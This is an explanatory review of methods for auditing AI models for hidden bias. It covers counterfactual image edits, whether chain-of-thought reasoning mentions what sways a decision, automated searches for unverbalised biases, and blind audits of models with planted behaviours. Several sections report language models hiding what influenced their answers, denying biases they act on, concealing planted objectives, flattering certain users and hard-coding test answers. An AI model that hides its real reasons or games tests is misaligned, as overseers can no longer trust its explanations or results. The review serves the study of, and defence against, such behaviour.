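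Some researchers use generators to change a feature they specify, which makes side effects easier to measure. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the direction of the X-ray was linked to the diagnosis to varying degrees. Editing the direction changed 11% of diagnoses when the data had no such link and 47% when the link was strongest. The edits may also have altered signs of fluid, which could explain the changes with no link. In a separate check of the generator, another classifier's reading for fluid matched the original in only 73% of images after a change of direction, though some mismatches could be that classifier's errors.

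Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, found a similar problem with a generator that had separate controls for seven features of skin lesions. Turning up the pigmentation control increased another feature, a blue-white veil, more than twice as much as it increased pigmentation, relative to the normal variation in each.

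The researchers then checked whether their audit could identify what a classifier had learned. The audit initially failed on a classifier meant to detect the veil, because that classifier's training images also differed in other features, such as blood vessels. The researchers then trained 16 new classifiers on images matched for the other features, and the audit identified the intended feature in all 16.

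They also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, which should have learned nothing about melanoma. About 13% of the tests on these classifiers still gave a statistically significant increase in the melanoma score, so an auditor who looked only for significant results would have raised false alarms. Six real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones did on average. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' finding about pigmentation, although the control changed other features too.

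## Stated reasoning: whether a model mentions what sways it

Language models can also explain their own decisions, so an auditor doesn't have to search for a change to the input that would reverse them. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an auditor who can see it doesn't need access to the weights. If a lending model rejects an applicant and its reasoning mentions her religion, the auditor has a strong lead. Religion may still have played a part if the reasoning covers only her income and debts.

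A model's chain of thought can leave out factors that influenced its decision. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can look like a complete account of a model's computation, but that models learn to write it because it helps them produce an output, and its contents depend on their training. For example, an applicant's name could lead a model to give less weight to her debts without appearing in the reasoning.

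Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. To check this, they usually run a counterfactual test and see whether the explanation mentions the changed detail.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that models' explanations can omit what sways their answers. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. They also took ambiguous questions about two people from an existing test for social bias and added weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible answer. Models could then cite the evidence to justify a choice that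 came from a stereotype.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse: an intelligent, compassionate man of 54, or a woman of 26 who liked helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped only the candidates' sexes, and GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never sex.

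Matton and colleagues then measured faithfulness more generally. They estimated how much changing each detail in a question shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited that detail, then calculated the correlation between the two. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, though the margins of error overlap heavily.

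The scores do not show that GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed a kind of caution. For example, one question described a rich man and a low-income man and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it frequently chose one of the men, although the question was just as ambiguous. Both GPT models' explanations left out people's social identity however much it affected the answer, so an auditor could not have used them to tell a biased answer from an unbiased one.

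### From hints to names

Later researchers put a hint, such as the user's own guess, in multiple-choice questions and checked whether reasoning models mentioned the hint when it changed their answer. Young cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

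These rates depend partly on the counting method and on which text the auditor can see. In related work, Young found that three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that shows only the answer may be withholding much of the evidence.

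A name is easier to overlook than a hint. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven mostly small models choose among five invented doctors and give a brief reason. A female name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white names. Ratings and fees mattered far more, so a short reason would be expected to focus on them. But the models mentioned sex or ethnicity in at most three reasons in 10,000, even though an effect of 2.5 points means that changing the doctor's sex altered the outcome for at least one doctor in 40.

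Asking a model directly what swayed it may not help. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) gave seven models dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different decisions. Swapping the sexes changed 8.1% of the models' choices on average. In 69% to 99% of these changed choices, depending on the model, the model sided with the woman both times. They also asked in the same prompt whether gender had influenced the choice, and the models often answered "No Influence" for choices that the swap had reversed. But a model sees only one version at a time, so it can't observe that its answer would have been different.

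How often the reasoning reveals a bias also varies with the bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted biases. When these models gave a biased answer, their reasoning used the relevant attribute 79% of the time for a racial bias, 44% for a gender bias and 9% for an age bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning of five ordinary models with bias in their answers, and found a correlation below 0.6 in most cases.

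Some researchers think looking for a mention is too narrow a test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models acting as judges make such predictions.

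These are good reasons not to dismiss stated reasoning altogether. An explanation that cites an applicant's debts may be true and may predict most of a lender's decisions. But if a bias changes three decisions in 100, an explanation can omit the bias and still predict the other 97, while missing the three that an auditor looking for bias needs to know about.

### Searching for unverbalised biases

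Karvonen and Marks found hiring biases that the models' reasoning did not mention, but they had decided in advance to test for race and sex bias. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that itself proposes which biases to test for and needs only black-box access to the model.

A concept, such as an applicant's religion, counts as an "unverbalised bias" if it meets two conditions. First, adding and removing the concept changes the model's decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other. Second, the model cites the concept as a reason in no more than 30% of the input pairs that got different decisions.

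The program first sorts the applications into ten clusters and gives three from each to a language model, OpenAI's o3. That model proposes concepts that might sway a decision and describes how to add or remove each one. It receives only the applications, not the decisions of the model under audit.

A second language model then writes two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. A third rates a sample of these pairs from 1 to 5 for how well they isolate the concept, and the program drops any concept where fewer than 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5. This step removed 42% of the concepts. It dropped résumé length because the shorter versions also lost some of the applicant's achievements, and school prestige because some pairs compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college.

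Next, the program collects the audited model's responses to the original applications. If more than 30% of the responses cite a concept as a reason, the program drops that concept to avoid running tests on it.

The program tests the remaining concepts in stages, starting with 200 pairs and doubling the number each time. At each stage it applies McNemar's test to the decisions. To limit false alarms, it divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts, so with 100 concepts the p-value must be below 0.0005. The pairs of job applications in the earlier worked example had a p-value of about 0.004 and would not pass.

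Checking the results repeatedly as they come in also produces false alarms, so the threshold is much stricter in the early stages:

threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the available pairs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the final threshold. For a final threshold of 0.0005, z is about 3.48. Halfway through the data, the program therefore stops early and reports a bias only if the p-value is below about 0.0000009. The program also stops testing a concept when its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. These two rules save about a third of the cost.

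At every stage, another language model reads the reasoning for the pairs that got different decisions, and the program drops the concept if the audited model cited it in more than 30% of them. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing the concept. In the worked example, 110 pairs got different decisions, so the model could cite race in up to 33 of them and the bias would still count as unverbalised. The exact limit matters little, because only about 8% of concepts had rates between 20% and 40%.

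### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models from 2025 or earlier. The hiring test used 1,336 résumés and one software engineering job, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. The table shows the unverbalised biases it found and how much each shifted the acceptance rate.

| Task | Favoured | Models affected | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
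| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

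Every bias involving sex favoured women, and every one involving race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. This agrees with what Karvonen and Marks found by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, suggest that training may have overcorrected, but neither group tested this.

About a third of the 95% confidence intervals for these shifts include zero, which looks odd after such strict significance tests. The researchers probably calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups of applicants. That formula ignores that each application appeared in both versions, so it makes the intervals too wide.

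The biases about language and tone were new. In one pair, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually written request for $73,937 to pay for a vacation, and its explanation described the purpose as a "significant red flag". In its explanation for the formally written version, the same finances outweighed this concern. The preference for Spanish speakers in hiring may have more to do with ethnicity than with language skills. In a follow-up on four other models, adding fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German made little difference. These figures come from only 200 pairs per model and are not corrected for multiple tests.

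The loan case described at the beginning, in which one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, also came from this search. Neither response cited religion. Across all the pairs where religion changed the decision, the model cited it 12.4% of the time. Another pair involved a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude treated the income as suspicious in its reasoning and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, Claude called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

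An auditor who read only one response from either pair might find its reasoning sensible. Even a full pair is weak evidence of bias, because the researchers collected only one answer to each version and used a setting that makes a model's answers vary at random. The evidence of bias is the imbalance across hundreds or thousands of pairs.

The search leaves out many of the largest effects because the models mention them. Moving a job applicant's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, but the models always cited location in their reasoning. Fluent English made a 21.5-point difference in hiring, where the models cited it 79% of the time, although they mostly left it unmentioned in lending. An employer who wants to know everything that sways a model therefore needs the concepts the search filtered out as well as the ones it reported.

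Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to make it more likely to mention these influences. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. In lending, the program filtered out about 97% of the significant concepts for both models because the models cited them in their reasoning, and each model had three unverbalised biases. But in earlier work on hints, reasoning models acknowledged the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models.

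### Grok's openness about demographics

Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalised biases, and none in university admissions, partly because it wrote freely about demographics. In admissions, it cited one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It guessed applicants' ethnicity from their surnames and wrote that one student "adds diversity value".

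If anything, such remarks suggest that race counted in the applicant's favour. Arcuschin and colleagues state that the underlying biases still exist in Grok, but they had no measurement for this concept because the program dropped it before comparing any pairs. There were 27 concepts that were unverbalised biases in some other model but not in Grok. The researchers attribute ten of these differences to Grok mentioning the concept and 17 to the lack of a significant effect. A short list of unverbalised biases can therefore come from a model that mentions its biases as well as from an unbiased one.

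A model's denial that a factor matters is also unreliable. In lending, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and called them irrelevant, yet it approved women 2.1 percentage points more often than men. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that when models had to choose which group of patients to help, a demographic cue sometimes pushed the choice in the opposite direction from the one intended. In those cases, the model's reasoning typically discussed fairness or discrimination, and the model often overcorrected.

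Instructions can also change whether a model mentions an influence without weakening that influence. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican, using a standard or a radical version of each identity. Its reasoning mentioned the assigned identity in 18% to 89% of cases. When they told it to hide the identity, the mentions fell to zero, but the identity shifted its answers at least as much as before.

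### How reliable the search is

To check that the program could find known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour each side of 20 concepts in turn. In 40 cases they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the program found 34 of these biases (85%), with the direction right every time. In another 40 cases they told the model to state the bias openly, and the program correctly filtered out all of them.

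This is good evidence that the program can separate hidden biases from open ones, but the test was easy. The hidden instructions were to "always" approve or reject certain applicants, which is a much stronger bias than a shift of three points. The 20 concepts also came from the program's own earlier proposals, so the test couldn't show how often it fails to propose the right concept.

The program tests only biases that a model proposes or an auditor adds. The proposals also vary from run to run. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's lending decisions, the program found a gender bias all five times but a bias about minority ethnicity only twice. Its strict thresholds also make it likely to miss small effects, so a concept's absence from the results is weak evidence that it has no influence.

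The rewritten applications are another source of error. A person who rated 75 pairs came within one point of the automated judge's rating in 80% of cases, so some pairs may differ in more than the intended concept. Some applications were also implausible, including one from a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia.

Even people find it hard to decide what counts as a mention. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses and agreed substantially but not completely. The program's judge, a language model, matched their consensus 84% of the time. It tended to flag mentions where the people found none, which removes real unverbalised biases from the results. The program missed six hidden biases in the planting test, all because the judge mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for mentions of the bias. The judge can also miss an indirect mention, such as when a model cites a hobby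 common in one group instead of naming the group.

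## Trials with planted biases: whether auditors find them

Arcuschin and colleagues could report that their program found 85% of the hidden biases in their test only because they had planted those biases themselves. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows in advance which biases a model has, if any. If an explanation shows nothing suspicious, the model may be unbiased or the method may have missed a bias, and a suspicious explanation may be a false alarm. Researchers therefore build some models with a known bias and some without it, and check whether a method can tell them apart.

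A good trial needs both biased and unbiased models. If a method flags 80% of biased models and 30% of unbiased ones, and 10 models out of 100 are biased, it will flag 8 biased models and 27 unbiased ones, so fewer than one in four of the flagged models is biased. A trial that used only biased models would measure the 80% detection rate but not the 30% false alarm rate.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

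Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious features in the training data of classifiers for three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The features were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each marked a single class. The researchers used the switching test described earlier to confirm that the resulting "spurious" models relied on the planted features and that the "normal" comparison models did not.

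They then made heat maps with four attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. They compared the maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They used the score to measure three things:

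- **Known feature:** how closely a spurious model's map of a tagged image matches an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Unknown feature:** how closely a spurious model's map of an untagged image matches a normal model's map. A high score is bad, because an auditor with no tagged images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** how closely a normal model's map of a tagged image matches the ideal map for a spurious model. A high score is bad, because the map blames a tag that the model ignores.

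The table shows the average scores for hand X-rays.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a lesser extent when the model did not. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). A heat map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew where to look.

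Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps can't reveal a feature the auditor doesn't know about. The scores in the table clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation. For the other methods, the maps from spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. But an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison, and two normal models might also produce different maps.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the auditor chooses. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted features and six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes directly, TCAV distinguished spurious models from normal ones without raising false alarms about the normal ones. It performed poorly on the blur. The scores for the six medical concepts alone didn't reveal the problem,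 so an auditor would have had to think of testing for a hospital tag. A related method finds concepts itself by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-point ranking had a similar limitation. For an image with a planted feature, the spurious model's most influential training examples included more images with the same feature. An auditor could notice this only by starting from such an image. A common check on these rankings could also mislead her. It measures how many of the top examples belong to the same class as the test image, and the spurious models scored higher on it than the normal ones, probably because every tagged training image belonged to the same class.

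### With and without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features, but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

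| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, no hint | Spurious model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, none of the explanations led people to reject the spurious models. The explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to a neutral 3, which is unlikely to keep a faulty model out of use. Training-point ranking lowered the rating of normal models just as much, so it made people more cautious without helping them find the fault. With a hint, only people who used TCAV rejected the spurious models, and only when the spurious feature was visible.

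### From hospital tags to social bias

A hospital tag is small, easy to recognise, and clearly should not affect a diagnosis. Race and sex are rarely so easy to isolate. Banerjee and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's race from features spread across a whole X-ray, so race is more like the blur than the tag. A proxy such as a postcode or a college may be easy to see, but people can disagree about whether a model should use it.

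In another respect, auditors looking for social bias have an easier task, because discrimination law lists attributes to check. This puts them in a similar position to the participants who got a hint. They still have to work out which proxies matter and which combinations of attributes the model is biased against.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained classifiers on small sets of images in which a misleading feature matched the right answer 98% of the time. In one test, that feature was sex. They used spectral relevance analysis, the heat-map clustering method that exposed the horse classifier, to find the rare images that broke the pattern. Each dataset had two groups of such images. In the test with sex, these were blond people of the sex that usually had other hair colours, and people with other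 hair colours of the sex that was usually blond.

The table's third column shows what share of the images the method assigned to each rare group actually had the feature in question. The last two columns show the classifier's accuracy, averaged over all four groups, before and after the most successful repair.

| Task | Misleading feature | Correct labels in the rare groups | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
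|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 100% and 82% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Sex | No usable labels | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | None usable and 73% | 55.3% | 81.3% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% | 72.5% | 83.9% |

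(The follicle data had a naturally occurring imbalance that was less extreme than 98%.)

Clustering worked well only for the coloured squares. In the hair colour task, it often grouped people by background colour instead of sex. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour was also correlated with hair colour in their sample, so this may have been a real fault, but an auditor who followed it up would have missed the planted one. In the tissue images, clustering picked out a black bar that covered part of a few pictures.

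Even the successful results depended on the researchers already knowing about the misleading feature. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done the same.

Sex may have been hard to find partly because the classifier relied on it less. Before any repair, the hair colour classifier averaged 72.7% accuracy across the groups, while the smile classifier was barely better than guessing. The rare groups were also small, with ten images each in the artificial datasets, and clustering might work better with more images.

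The method described earlier, in which a "teacher" checks counterfactual images before they join the training data, was the most successful repair overall. It gave the highest average accuracy in six of nine tests and was the only repair that helped much when the misleading feature was sex. It doesn't need group labels, so it avoids the clustering problem. However, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and Bender had helped develop the method.

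### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

An auditor may find the right feature and still fail to recognise that using it is unfair. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people made decisions with the help of a biased model. Explanations made them more likely to recognise the model as unfair when it used a protected attribute directly, but had no significant effect on how fair they thought it was when the bias came through a proxy.

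In both cases, seeing explanations made people's decisions less equal between men and women, even though they had become better at recognising the unfairness in the direct case. The researchers suggest that explanations help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. When a lender rejects someone because of their postcode, the decision can sound like ordinary caution, so its unfairness can be harder to notice than that of a rejection based on race.

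These results concern people who use a model to make decisions, and a trained auditor might do better. But expertise may not be enough if the auditor sees only individual explanations, because an explanation that mentions a postcode doesn't show which group lives there. The audited party can also supply explanations designed to mislead.

### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have also run trials in which auditors investigate a model without knowing what its developers planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue "reward hacking" (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this objective. They then gave four teams different levels of access to the model, and three found the objective. With only four teams, the trial can't separate the effect of access from that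 of skill. In another 2025 trial, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made 56 models by training each behaviour in through either example conversations or documents describing it, then using one of two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

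The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had a helper model write many different passages for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. When the auditor had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used the tool in two thirds of those runs.

Tools that required access to the model's internals gave mixed results. They helped most on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four points. The worst tool steered the model's activations towards honesty, which cut the auditor's overall success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the auditor wasted time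 investigating.

The auditor could also fail to interpret useful evidence. Some models had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of such problems, but the auditor responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

These trials are relevant to the dispute over access, but they don't settle it for social bias. Reward hacking and flattery can appear in a single answer, but a bias against a group is a difference between answers and may be too small to see without hundreds of pairs. Developers also don't usually train models to hide a social bias, and an ordinary bias may come from all of a model's training rather than from brief extra training on one behaviour.

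One behaviour in AuditBench is closer to a social bias because it depends on who is asking. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this through ordinary chat, and no inside-access tool helped. On two of these models, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a helper prompted the models to write the user's messages. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

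### Blind audits for race, sex and age

*How to train your model organism* describes a trial much closer to an audit for social bias. A "model organism" is a model in which researchers have planted a behaviour to study it. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions to each have one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on the answers, not the reasoning.

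The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. The researchers told it that it was examining a medical model that might or might not be biased. It started with ten of the medical model's answers, including three from cases where the bias applied and two from cases with the demographic detail changed. The researchers kept accuracy similar across the kinds of case, so that wrong answers alone would not reveal the bias. The auditor could then write its own medical cases. Another model rated the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true bias.

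Across 163 biased models, the auditor did best on race and worst on age. When the models gave biased answers, their reasoning also mentioned race most often and age least often. The more often a model's reasoning used the planted bias, the better the auditor did with black-box access alone (rank correlation 0.79). The auditor therefore relied heavily on reasoning that revealed the bias, which ordinary models often don't produce.

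All three inside-access tools improved the results for race. One of them, the Jacobian lens, translates a model's activations into words. For a question about the right dose for an Asian man, it produced words including "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor had previously described only unsound or dangerous treatment, but with the lens it identified the problem as underdosing. Its average score for that model rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

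For age, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In one case, a steered model discussed lithium, a drug the question had not mentioned. The auditor spent a whole run on the theory that the model always linked bipolar disorder with lithium, and never tested the patient's age in any steered run on that model. Its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

The auditor might have done better if it had used more of its 15 turns, since it used an average of only 3.4 when it had no inside access. It spent more turns on the age bias than on the others, but without knowing which attribute to vary, it still did worst there.

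These scores probably overstate how well auditors would find bias in ordinary models. One model with the age bias chose the biased answer in 72% of the relevant cases, while the unverbalised biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found shifted decisions by at most six percentage points. A few sample answers can reveal the larger bias but not the smaller ones. All 163 models were biased, so the scores also don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly report bias in an unbiased one.

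The results also depend on how researchers plant a bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability. Training had an even larger effect in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues. Averaged across tools, their auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.
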